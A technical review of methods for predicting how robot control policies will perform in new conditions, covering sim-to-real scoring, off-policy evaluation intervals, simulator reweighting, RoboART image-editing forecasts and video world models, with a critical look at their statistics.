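Noise affects intervals and correlations as well. Suppose the true rate is 0.7 and a predictor correctly gives an interval of 0.65 to 0.75. After 20 trials, the measured rate will fall inside that interval only about 53% of the time, so an evaluator who treats the measured rate as the truth will wrongly conclude that the interval is too narrow. The effect on correlations depends on how much the policies' true rates differ. If five policies have true rates spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected Pearson correlation between a perfect predictor's forecasts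 and rates measured over 20 trials each is roughly 0.95. If the true rates run only from 0.45 to 0.55, the expected correlation is about 0.3.

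## Estimating return from recorded trajectories

Developers who train robot policies in simulation have to decide which ones to try on a real robot, where trials are slow. Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, proposed scoring the candidates using existing recordings. Their robot was a mechanical hand that turns a block to match one target orientation after another. An episode ends when the hand drops the block or completes 50 rotations, and the return is the number of successful rotations.

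### A score made from prediction errors

The method trains two neural networks, a policy and a *dynamics model*, on the same simulated experience. The dynamics model takes the current state and action and assigns a probability to each possible change of state by the next time step. Zhang and colleagues apply it to about 500 recordings from real hands, each 20 to 3,000 time steps long. The policy's score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each change that occurred, and lower scores are better. Any policy can make the recordings, even a poor one, so the policy being scored never has to run on the real hand.

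The score measures the dynamics model's errors, not the policy's. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two are correlated, and they give both networks the same architecture, settings and training data to make this more likely. If training in simulation didn't prepare the dynamics model for the real hand, it probably didn't prepare the policy either.

The expected score has two parts:

expected score = H(P) + KL(P ‖ M)

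H(P) is the randomness of the target environment, and KL(P ‖ M) measures how far the model's probabilities M are from the true ones P. When several policies share one set of recordings, H(P) is the same for all of them, so differences in the score come from the models. H(P) changes with the environment, so a noisier environment gets a worse score even if the model describes it perfectly and the noise doesn't harm the policy.

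This matters for the first experiment, which took place entirely in simulation. Zhang and colleagues set the simulator's parameters in three ways (at their calibrated values, at the limits of their ranges, or anywhere in between) and combined each with three sets of disturbances: none, delayed and noisy actions, and those two plus wind, slack in the motors and a block that sometimes sticks. Across the nine combinations, one of which was the training environment, the score and the policy's performance had a correlation of about −0.99. The paper labels this figure R², which cannot be negative. The correlation is strong, but it may arise partly because noise makes an environment both harder to predict and harder to act in.

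### Trials on the real hand

Zhang and colleagues ran eight policies from three training runs on the real hand, for 20 episodes each. They switched policies every five episodes so that wear on the hand would affect them all equally. They also scored older policies for which they already had results.

| Policies | Scores | Mean successful rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (SAC) | 80.7, 61.6, 59.4 | 1.55, 3.35, 3.95 |
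| Run 2 (SAC) | 58.6, 58.8 | 3.75, 3.70 |
| Run 3 (SAC) | 73.7, 59.0, 63.0 | 1.90, 3.15, 2.55 |
| Older policies (SAC) | 59.5, 68.8, 68.5, 55.4, 59.4 | 16.5, 4.4, 2.6, 17.3, 30.7 |
| Older policies (PPO) | 46.3, 43.6, 42.3 | 17.2, 15.7, 20.4 |

In the third run, the score got worse between the second and third policies, and average rotations fell from 3.15 to 2.55. Over the same interval, the variety of the simulated training environments kept increasing, which developers had taken as a sign of better real performance. The p-value for the fall in rotations is 0.43, so two equally good policies would often differ this much over 20 episodes each. The score and the rotations changed in the same direction, but the trial was too small to confirm that the third policy was really worse.

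Across all eight policies in the three runs, the correlation between score and rotations is −0.92. The score would have helped a developer avoid the two early policies that averaged fewer than two rotations. The two policies in the second run had similar scores and performed similarly.

It does not tell the developer how many rotations to expect. A score of 59.4 is an average of logarithms, not a number of rotations, so nobody can check its calibration until someone fits a map from scores to returns. A straight line through the eight policies gives

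expected rotations ≈ 9.4 − 0.10 × score

This line predicts about 3.5 rotations for each of the older SAC policies, which scored 59.5 and 59.4, but they achieved 16.5 and 30.7. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zhang and colleagues added dynamics models to these policies only afterwards, and the hand may have been in a different condition when the policies ran. But a developer would face the same difficulty in applying the mapping from score to rotations to a new batch of policies. A single mapping also could not serve both algorithms, since PPO policies with scores near 44 did about as well as SAC policies with scores of 55 to 60.

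The condition of a robot hand can greatly affect how well a policy performs. Zhang and colleagues ran one policy for turning a Rubik's cube in eight deployments, on three hands with varying wear and calibration, and its average ranged from 4.3 to 20.3 rotations. The score ranked the deployments correctly, but they calculated each deployment's score from recordings of that same deployment, after its result was already known.

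### Estimating a new policy's return from old logs

A larger body of research addresses an easier problem, in which the policy is new but the environment is familiar. These methods predict the return itself, with intervals. In *off-policy evaluation*, the evaluator estimates the new policy's return from logs of another policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such estimates as a check before deployment and notes that evaluating a policy takes less data than finding a good one, because the logs need to cover only what that policy would do.

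One method is *importance weighting*. The probability of a logged episode is a product of the policy's probabilities of choosing each action and the environment's probabilities of responding as it did. If both policies act in the same environment, the environment's part cancels when one divides the episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. This leaves

weight = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

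where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. Multiplying each logged return by its weight and averaging gives an estimate of the new policy's return. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often count for more. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the environment works, only how likely each policy was to take each action.

Multiplying the ratios of the new policy's action probabilities to the old policy's can make the estimate unreliable in long episodes. Suppose the old policy picks the better of two actions 55% of the time and the new one picks it 95% of the time. A ten-step episode in which every choice is the better one has a weight of about 236. On average, only one logged episode in 395 is like this, but such episodes account for 60% of the expected weight. A set of 200 logged episodes will probably contain none of them.

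The *direct method* instead uses the logs to learn a model of the environment or the expected future reward of each action, then evaluates the new policy with it. This avoids the huge weights, but the estimates are biased. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) studies how to construct confidence intervals for these estimates with the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws many new datasets from the logs at random, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed, and recomputes the estimate for each. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimate might have differed with other logs. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) lists several alternatives to the bootstrap and notes that nearly all assume a policy fixed in advance. Intervals are harder to construct for the best policy when it must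 itself be estimated from data.

### Logs that lack an action

Kostrikov and Nachum prove that the bootstrap gives correct intervals under two main conditions. First, the dataset must be large enough, because the guarantee holds only in the limit of a large dataset. Second, every combination of state and action that the new policy would produce must occur in the logs with at least some minimum probability. They concede that the second condition almost never holds when states or actions are continuous, as they are for most robots.

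Suppose a robot has logged 1,000 grasps, all from above, and 900 succeeded. A new policy grasps from the side in a random half of its attempts, and side grasps succeed only 20% of the time, so its true success rate is 55%. A model fitted to the logs has no data on side grasps and may predict that they also succeed 90% of the time. It would then estimate the new policy's success rate at 90%. Bootstrapping the logs would not reveal the error, because no resampled dataset contains a side grasp either. The estimates would vary only with which grasps from above were resampled, giving a 95% interval of about 88% to 92%.

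Importance weighting errs in the other direction. Each logged grasp has a weight of 0.5, so the estimate is 45%, with an interval of about one point either way. This in effect counts side grasps as failures. The average weight should be close to 1, so an average of 0.5 is a warning sign. More logs of the same kind would shrink both intervals without moving them towards 55%. The evaluator can conclude only that the rate lies between about 45%, if side grasps always fail, and 95%, if they always succeed.

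A few side grasps would not be enough. If the logs held two among the 1,000, about 14% of the resampled datasets would contain neither, and for those the estimate would jump back to the model's default. Kostrikov and Nachum smooth out such jumps by pulling all estimates towards a default. The resulting intervals are correct for a biased version of the policy's return, but in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, some of them missed the true return.

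Recent work has not removed the need for overlap. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) constructs intervals with guaranteed coverage for single decisions, where conventional methods fell short of the stated level, but notes that its results may suffer when the policies overlap too little. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025), which studies treatment effects, found that the coverage of a standard interval fell sharply as overlap broke down. It adds a separate allowance for the cases without overlap, which widens the interval. Choosing a different estimator may not help. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) compared procedures for choosing among estimators on logs that covered the new policy poorly, and found none that did well throughout. The procedure that was generally most reliable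 still did worse than random choice in one environment.

### How researchers measure coverage

To test an interval's coverage, researchers need an environment where they know the true return and can collect logs repeatedly. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) sampled 200 sets of logs for each setting, computed an interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the true return. Its method considers every reweighting of the logged steps that stays close to the original data and is consistent with the environment's dynamics, then uses the lowest and highest resulting returns as the interval's endpoints. This requires two optimizations, while the bootstrap requires one for each resampled dataset.

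These intervals had close to the intended coverage in a choice between two actions and in two small simulated worlds, and they were generally narrower than those of three methods that use importance weighting. The test was reasonably precise, because with 200 sets of logs, chance alone moves a measured coverage of 95% by about 1.5 percentage points. The logging policies were also quite different from the policies under evaluation. In FrozenLake, a simulated slippery grid, random noise had reduced the logging policy's average reward from 0.74 to 0.24.

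The result for Reacher, a simulated arm with continuous movements, is weaker evidence. Dai and colleagues replaced the true value with the median estimate of many neural networks trained on logged data, so the test would miss any error common to all the networks. They did this to set aside the networks' approximation error, which is reasonable for studying their statistical theory, but someone deciding whether to deploy the arm needs intervals that account for that error. Even with this substitute, the intervals' coverage fell short.

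Kostrikov and Nachum also used 200 sets of logs on FrozenLake. Their intervals approached the correct coverage as the logs grew, but contained the true value far too rarely with fewer than 50 episodes. With a single logged step, every resampled dataset is identical, so the interval shrinks to a point. Adding copies of the data with rewards shifted up and down by a quarter of their standard deviation brought coverage close to the intended level, usually slightly above it. They found that this shift size worked in their environments, but it isn't guaranteed to work elsewhere.

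### Adding synthetic trajectories

When real logs are scarce, an evaluator can train a generative model on them and produce any number of artificial episodes. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows that simply pooling these with the real episodes can give misleading results. In tests on stock control, a simulated sepsis ward, HalfCheetah, and hospital records of patients receiving potassium, importance weighting on the pooled data always gave intervals that missed the true value. The model's bias shifted the estimates, and the large number of artificial episodes made the intervals around them narrow.

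Mandyam and colleagues use real episodes to estimate and remove the bias. Their main estimator has the form

estimate = average synthetic return + average of (weighted real return − synthetic return from the same starting state)

The synthetic episodes follow the new policy, and importance weights reweight the real ones to match it. If the model is too optimistic, the second term is negative on average and cancels the error. The interval accounts for the variance of both terms. A second method gives intervals for episodes that begin in a particular state.

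The first method's 95% intervals covered the true value in 96% to 98% of runs, and the second's in 92% to 98%. Each figure comes from only 50 runs, or 25 for HalfCheetah. When 48 of 50 intervals cover the true value, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%, so these tests are too small to detect a moderate shortfall. By comparison, *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) used 10,000 simulation runs for a single-decision problem.

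The synthetic data did not make the intervals much narrower. For the sepsis ward, the first method's interval was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.48 for the better of two importance-weighting intervals that used only real data. For stock control the difference was under 1%, and in the other two cases the new interval was slightly wider than the best of the old ones. The main benefit is that a poor generative model no longer spoils the interval.

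Both methods assume that the two policies overlap and that the evaluator knows how likely the old policy was to take each action. In the stock-control case, the old policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability, about 0.091 each. Misstating most of these probabilities by 0.01 reduced coverage to 90% for the first method and 84% for the second.

### When a calibrated model gives the right return

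Many of these methods rely on a learned model of the environment. A theorem in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) seems to show that this model doesn't have to be very good. If the states are discrete and the model is calibrated, the value of a policy calculated with the model equals its true value. The model's predictions for individual steps can be vague, as long as its probabilities match the observed frequencies.

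The proof starts from the fact that a calibrated model's average forecast for each next state equals the frequency with which that state occurs. When the policy runs for long enough in the true environment, the share of time it spends in each state settles to the *stationary distribution*. Taking a step with the model from this distribution leaves the shares unchanged, just as a step in the real environment does. The policy therefore spends the same share of time in every state under the model as in reality, and earns the same average reward.

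The theorem requires the model to be calibrated on the stationary distribution of the policy under evaluation, in the true environment. Calibration on other data is not enough, because a model's errors can cancel in logs that mix different situations. If the logs contain equal numbers of slow and fast movements, a model that ignores speed may be calibrated on them and still overestimate how often a policy that always moves fast will keep hold of the object.

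An evaluator would have to run the new policy in the new environment for a long time to check calibration where the theorem requires it, and could then average the rewards from that run without using the model. The theorem also concerns only a long-run average, not the return from a particular starting state. For example, a model that assigns every next state its overall frequency, regardless of the current state, satisfies the condition but cannot distinguish starting states with high returns from those with low returns.

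Malik and colleagues used recalibration for a different purpose, to help agents plan. They recalibrated a model of demand for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador, and an agent used it to order perishable stock over the following three months. Combined waste and unmet demand fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units. This is good evidence that recalibration can improve decisions, but they did not test whether the model's predicted returns matched the actual ones. They also acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can work well for planning if it ranks actions correctly.

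### Reweighting a simulator to match a new environment

Off-policy evaluation changes the policy and keeps the environment. Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, do the reverse. They run a policy in a simulator and reweight the results to estimate its return in the real environment. Because the policy is the same in both, its action probabilities cancel, and what remains at each step is the ratio

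ζ = P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a)

where s′ is the next state. In one of their tests, an agent on a grid moved in a wrong direction 30% of the time in the simulator and 10% of the time in the target environment. A correct move there has a weight of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a wrong one has a weight of 0.1/0.3, or 0.33.

Nobody knows these ratios for a real robot, so Katdare and colleagues train neural networks to estimate them from simulated steps and steps recorded in the target environment. As with the robot hand, the recordings can come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Unlike the robot hand's score, the output is an expected return in the same units as the actual return.

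Both difficulties of importance weighting also arise when the trajectories come from a simulator. First, anything that can happen in reality must have some chance of happening in the simulator, because no weight can add a slipping object to simulations in which objects never slip. Second, the weights multiply over time. In the grid example with the true ratios, about 6,000 weighted simulations of 50 steps provide only as much information as one unweighted run in the target environment. Katdare and colleagues prove an upper limit on their method's error that grows exponentially with episode length, and in practice they kept episodes to roughly 100 steps. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, their estimates got worse as the difference in gravity between the simulator and the target environment grew.

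Katdare and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm that a simple controller moved to five goal positions, ten times each. The average return was −0.911. The simulator alone predicted −1.181 and the reweighted simulator predicted −1.095, so reweighting removed about a third of the error. They report a standard deviation of 0.101 for their estimate, but they do not give an interval with a stated probability or test coverage. They could not have measured coverage with one controller on one arm, because that takes many pairs of predicted and actual returns, preferably from environments that differ from the simulator in different ways.

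## Predicting a robot's success rate from edited camera images

Reweighting a simulator requires recordings from the target environment, which a developer may not have. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) instead forecasts a robot's success rate from ordinary camera images and a written description of the change in environment. In red teaming, people look for weaknesses in a plan or system by acting as its opponent. Predictive red teaming means forecasting which conditions a policy will do badly in, and how badly, without running the robot in them.

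The grasping robot's success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% when the table height changed by a few centimetres, but stayed roughly the same when a person stood close by. This would have been hard to guess, because the policy had learned from objects in many positions and so might have been expected to handle the change in table height better than the person.

### From a photograph to a forecast

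The method, RoboART, starts with the first camera images from ordinary episodes held out from the policy's training. An image generator, Imagen 3, edits them according to a written instruction, such as to add a person near the table. It edits the views from the robot's overhead and wrist cameras separately. To imitate a new table height, Imagen 3 recolours the table mat, and the researchers then zoom in on the table.

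The generator makes four versions of each image. A vision-language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, checks whether any of them shows the requested change and selects the best. If none does, RoboART discards the image. The researchers gave Gemini only a short form of the instruction because it rejected many acceptable edits when given the full one. They used 100 edited images for each condition.

The robot's policy then processes these images. Part of its network turns what the robot observes into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from which the rest of the network works out a movement. RoboART compares the embedding a of an edited image with the embedding b of an ordinary training image by their *cosine distance*:

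distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and it grows as they diverge. The average distance to the k nearest training images is the edited image's anomaly score. RoboART flags the image as an anomaly if this score exceeds a threshold, and predicts

success rate = 1 − (flagged images / all edited images)

Because the embeddings come from the policy itself, the same edited images can produce different forecasts for two policies.

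### A forecast with one fixed point

RoboART sets the threshold so that the formula gives the correct success rate in normal conditions. It uses *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that set limits by ranking the scores of held-out examples. Given n validation images from normal conditions and a success rate R in those conditions, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)R rounded up.

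Suppose there are 70 validation images and the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time. Since 71 × 0.65 is 46.15, the threshold is the 47th smallest score. The other 23 scores above it are counted as failures, so the formula gives a success rate of 67%, close to the actual 65%. Suppose the threshold is 0.03, and an edited image of a blue table has distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 to its five nearest training images. Its score is 0.04, which is above the threshold, so RoboART flags it. If RoboART flags 70 of the 100 blue-table images, it predicts a 30% success rate with a blue table.

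The conformal method guarantees that RoboART will flag a new ordinary image with at most 35% probability, averaged over possible sets of validation images. This guarantee doesn't cover the policy's failures or changed conditions. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) sets a similar threshold for a failure detector and describes it as "a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee".

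The formula therefore matches the success rate in normal conditions by construction, and every other forecast extrapolates from that match. The ordinary images above the threshold need not come from the episodes in which the robot fails. Suppose the policy fails 35% of the time because objects slip, and a blue table pushes another 35 of every 100 images over the threshold without affecting the grip. RoboART would predict a success rate of 30%, but the real rate would still be 65%.

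The fixed point of 65% is uncertain because Majumdar and colleagues estimated it from only 30 trials. Those trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from just under 50% to about 80%, and an error in the estimate shifts the forecasts for all conditions. The method also needs more validation images for more reliable policies. With 70 images and a success rate of 95%, the threshold is the 68th score, so it depends on a few unusual images. Above about 98.6%, the threshold would be the 71st score, which doesn't exist.

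Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) had used the same approach for image classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They set a threshold on the classifier's confidence so that the share of familiar images above it equalled the classifier's accuracy on those images. They then predicted that its accuracy on new, unlabelled images would equal the share of those images above the same threshold. Across many kinds of distribution shift, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

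But they also proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift. In their example, the same unlabelled data imply one error rate if the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same, and a different one if only the proportions of the labels have changed. There is no way to tell from the unlabelled data which has happened. The robot's images have the same limitation, so RoboART's predictions have to depend on an assumption about how unfamiliarity relates to failure.

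### Twelve changed conditions

Majumdar and colleagues tested the forecasts on a robot arm that grasps blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit. They trained two *diffusion policies*, which produce a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. Both learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations, all in the same light on a pink background. The "hybrid" policy can also pick a single point for the arm to reach and have a motion planner work out the route. Its embedding has 512 numbers, while the plain policy's has 515 × 513, or about 264,000. Both policies succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions.

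The researchers then ran each policy at least 20 times in each of twelve changed conditions, more than 500 trials in total. The conditions were red, green or blue light, a red, green or blue table background, one of four distracting objects (two trash cans, a laptop and a candle), a person close to the table, and a different table height.

| | Hybrid policy | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between predicted and real success rate, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
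| Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ), edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average gap, real images | 20 points | 21 points |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Majumdar and colleagues describe the gaps for edited images as roughly what noise would produce in about 20 trials. This is fair for the hybrid policy but too generous for the plain one. At success rates between 10% and 65%, noise from 20 trials would produce an average gap of only about 5 to 9 points. The plain policy's gaps average 19 points over twelve conditions, which is almost certainly too large to be chance, though a single gap of that size could be. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, subtracting the noise leaves an average error of about 6 points for the hybrid policy and 17 for the plain one.

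Whether an average gap of 10 or 19 points is good also depends on how well a simpler forecast would do, which the paper does not report. If the measured rates were spread evenly between 10% and 65%, predicting the normal 65% everywhere would be off by an average of 27.5 points, so RoboART would be a clear improvement for both policies. Predicting the midpoint of 37.5% everywhere would be off by about 14 points, and only the hybrid policy's forecasts would beat that. However, nobody would know the midpoint before running trials.

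A random ordering of twelve conditions would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 less than 1% of the time, so RoboART did detect real differences, but most of these could be differences between broad types of change. For the hybrid policy, RoboART correctly predicted that table height would do the most harm, background and lighting would do moderate harm, and objects or a person would do little. If the real success rates followed that order exactly, ranking the three groups correctly and guessing the order within each would give an average correlation of 0.81. The result is therefore weak evidence that RoboART can rank conditions within a group, such as red and green light.

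Accuracy also depended on k and on the number of training images used for comparison. Across fifteen combinations of these settings, the average gap for the hybrid policy ranged from 10 to 23 points, and the headline result is the smallest of these gaps. For the plain policy, the gap varied less, from 19 to 25 points, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.75. These comparisons used the same twelve conditions as the headline results, so those results may slightly overstate RoboART's accuracy. Someone applying RoboART to a new policy would have to choose the settings without any trials in changed conditions.

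### Real images in place of edited ones

Majumdar and colleagues also ran the anomaly detector on real images from the start of the trials in each condition. The forecasts were worse than those from edited images, even though using real images removes any error due to editing. The average gap doubled to 20 points for the hybrid policy and rose slightly to 21 for the plain policy.

These forecasts used only about 20 images per condition, compared with 100 edited ones. Even if the share of flagged images matched the failure rate exactly in the long run, two independent samples of 20 would differ by an average of up to 13 points. Noise therefore probably explains much of the gap, but not all. Errors in the editing and the detector may also have partly cancelled each other out in the main test.

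The result for the plain policy is not a true forecast, because the researchers changed the threshold after the usual one flagged most of the real images from the changed conditions. They recalculated it as if the policy normally succeeded 80% of the time, which moves it from the 47th score to the 57th with 70 validation images. The formula then no longer holds in normal conditions, where it would predict a success rate of about 80%. The researchers suggest that the small number of validation images and the very large embedding made the threshold unreliable.

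### Choosing new training data

A forecast that only ranks conditions correctly can still be useful for improving a policy. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new training episodes in each of the three conditions with the lowest forecasts for the hybrid policy: blue light, a blue background and the changed table height. After further training, the policy's success rate was two to seven times as high in those conditions and two to five times as high in the other lighting and background colours. The researchers did not train a second policy on an equal amount of data from other conditions, so it is unclear how much the forecasts contributed.

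*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with Majumdar as senior author, used similarity between embeddings to estimate which changes more training data would help with. In simulation, this was tested on three tasks, with either 20 or 100 new demonstrations. In five of the six cases, it led to a higher success rate than spreading the data equally over all changes. In the sixth, the success rate was 73.4%, compared with 78.5% for equal spreading. In tests with a real robot, the similarity measure identified the most valuable pair of changes in two of three tasks, but did not always rank the others correctly. Real success rates were still a slightly better guide.

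### Unfamiliar images and failed attempts

RoboART's formula counts each unfamiliar image as a failure, but robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested OpenVLA, a policy that takes images and written instructions, in 1,400 simulated runs under seven kinds of shift. It succeeded in 751 of them. They also trained a detector to recognize shifted inputs from the first image and the instruction. The detector flagged all 200 runs with a changed camera, yet OpenVLA succeeded in 45 of those runs.

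Across all seven shifts, the policy failed in 51% of the 1,184 runs that the detector flagged and in 21% of the 216 that it did not. Unfamiliarity therefore helps predict failure, but counting every flagged run as a failure would have predicted a success rate of 15% when the real one was 54%. These results don't directly test RoboART, whose threshold depends on the normal success rate. They are more encouraging for ranking the shifts, since camera changes had both the highest share of flagged runs (100%) and the highest failure rate (77.5%), and changes to object layout had the lowest of both (61% and 27.5%).

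Similarly noticeable changes can also have very different effects. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compares 80 pairs of simulated household episodes, with and without a change. The strongest change in lighting reduced successes only from 59 to 57, although it altered the outcome of 18 episodes, ten from success to failure and eight from failure to success. A moderate change in camera orientation reduced successes from 59 to 44, while a stronger one reduced them to 48. A distance-based forecast would be wrong here if it predicted fewer successes the further the camera turned, though a difference of four episodes may be due to chance.

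Measuring distance in the policy's own embeddings should filter out some harmless changes. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings on a pick-and-place task. Embeddings from robot policies generally moved further when a change called for different behaviour, such as a new object position, than when it altered only the scene's appearance. Embeddings from networks without robot training separated the two kinds of change less well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also favours the policy's embeddings over raw images for detectors that run during an episode. Both papers support RoboART's choice of measure, but they do not establish that failures increase by the same amount as flagged images.

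### Changes that an edited image misses

A robot can also fail in a scene that looks familiar. *EqC* (2026), which describes a system for detecting failures as they happen, notes that robots in normal setups often fail because of slipping contact, a blocked view or accumulating control errors. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that RoboART can't detect changes that don't alter the image, such as heavier objects. If every object doubled in weight, the forecast would stay at about 65% even if the gripper could no longer lift them. The changed table height is a partial exception, because it moves the objects relative to the overhead camera, which changes the image. But the edit also recolours the mat, so the colour change may partly explain the low forecast.

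RoboART uses only images from the start of an episode. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues point out that some differences, for example in precise insertion tasks, appear only after the robot starts working. Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing images from several moments in each episode. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* combines edited images with a video model that generates the rest of the episode.

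The edited images can also differ from what the robot's cameras would record. Majumdar and colleagues mention that their lighting edits leave shadows unchanged and that an added object may look different in the overhead and wrist camera images. Automatic exposure could also cause a mismatch. An image edited to darken the scene might be much darker than what a camera like Cowling's would record, which would make the forecast too low.

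For changes in physical properties, Majumdar and colleagues recommend simulation, although they warn that simulated camera images often differ greatly from real ones. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, 2025) used simulation to find changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail. On a real robot arm, these shapes reduced success from 90% to as little as 22.5%, and further training on individual shapes restored it to as much as 90%. The real results closely matched the simulated ones.

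## Video models and simulators as predictors of robot success

RoboART uses only the first image of an episode, so it cannot detect failures that begin after the robot starts to move. A simulator can, because it runs the policy through whole episodes and predicts the share that succeed. Engineers traditionally build simulators from the laws of physics and must specify the shape, mass and friction of every object. Robotics researchers now also use video models, which learn from recordings how a scene changes when a robot moves. A video model that takes the robot's actions as input is one kind of *world model*. It can start from photographs of a real scene and doesn't need a hand-written description of cloth or liquids, but the video it generates may not obey physics.

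### A policy acting inside a video

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, researchers at Google DeepMind further trained the video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots at work. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned poses and generates the images the cameras would record as the robot moves through those poses. The robot, the two-armed ALOHA 2, has four cameras (above, to the side and on both wrists), and the model generates all four views together.

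A simulated episode starts from real photographs and a written instruction. The policy chooses about a second of movement, the video model generates the frames that should result, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next movement. After eight seconds of video, a person judges whether the robot completed the task. The predicted success rate is the share of videos judged successful.

The researchers tested eight checkpoints (versions of a policy saved during development) on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of starting scene and instruction, with some instructions containing spelling mistakes or written in another language, and tried the same combinations on real robots. Including the tests described below, they ran more than 1,600 real trials. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, but they correlated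 strongly with them and ranked the eight policies accurately.

The researchers next tested five of the checkpoints under four kinds of shift, adding a coloured cloth, a small plush toy, a large plush toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle, such as a toy jeep or a blue teacup. An image generator edited these into the overhead photograph, and another version of Veo 2 produced matching images for the other three cameras. The researchers then recreated the edited scenes as closely as they could with real objects.

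For the strongest policy, the video model predicted that plush toys would reduce its success rate the least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The real trials broadly matched this order. Across the shifts, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06, where 0 means that no pair is in the wrong order. The predicted rates were again too low.

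The correlation of 0.86 rests on very few points. If it covers only the four shifts, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. If a single swapped pair caused the rank violation, the real success rates of those two conditions differed by 12 points, which is not negligible. Comparing policies under each shift adds some support. The correlation was strong for cloths and plush toys. It was less informative for unfamiliar objects because every policy did badly on them, which left little difference between policies to predict.

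The videos can also show how a policy fails. When the researchers asked the strongest policy to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a more familiar banana instead. When they asked it to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, the simulated robot closed the lid on the scissors. The real robot did the same when the researchers set up the scene with props. The videos are useful for finding dangerous behaviour, but a few confirmed examples aren't enough to estimate how often such behaviour would occur or how many dangers the videos missed.

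### Why the ranking is more reliable than the rate

An error that is the same for all eight checkpoints doesn't change their ranking, but the robot's owner needs to know whether the real success rate is above 90%. If the video model predicts 75%, the real rate could be 80%, which is too low to use the arm, or 95%, which is high enough.

The owner could correct the predictions if the gap were known and stable. The Google DeepMind researchers describe several flaws in the generated videos, but they do not identify which of them makes the predictions too low. Without a known cause, the owner has little reason to assume that the gap will be the same for another robot or kind of shift. The real success rates are also approximate, since with 80 trials a measured rate near 50% has a margin of about 11 points either way.

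### Accuracy against a robot or against another simulator

In 2026, several groups published new video models for evaluating policies. Some compared the models' predictions with results from real robots, and others with results from a physics simulator, which is easier to run but may itself be wrong.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real success rates for 18 policies controlling a robot arm that moved toys, stacked blocks and folded a towel. Each policy had 50 simulated trials and 20 real ones, and the two rates had a correlation of 0.88. This is close to the best result the test could have shown. If the policies' true success rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points, trial noise would limit even a perfect simulator to about 0.9.

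HF-WM, a model in Tu, Wang and colleagues' *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), did better still. The paper compared its predicted success rates with real results for six policies, each in the same 90 sessions. The correlation was 0.983, the average gap was 2.4 points, and the rank violation was 0.002. That violation came from two policies with equal predicted rates whose real results differed by one success.

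However, this task was easier than predicting how a policy will perform in an untried environment. HF-WM received the first image and the full sequence of actions that the policy had taken, so the policy had to run before HF-WM could make its prediction. A model that follows the actions closely may also be able to infer the outcome from them. For example, a robot that misses a cup may go back and try again instead of carrying it to the shelf.

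*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) let policies act on frames generated by a video model, as in the Veo study, but took the true success rates from LIBERO, a physics simulator. It ran eight policies from the same 300 starting states in the video model and in LIBERO. The video model ranked all eight correctly, and its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average. For a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, two independent sets of 300 runs would differ by about 3 points on average through chance alone. The shared starting states should reduce that noise somewhat, but the test still found little sign of systematic error. The test involved no shift, since every policy had been trained for the ten tasks used.

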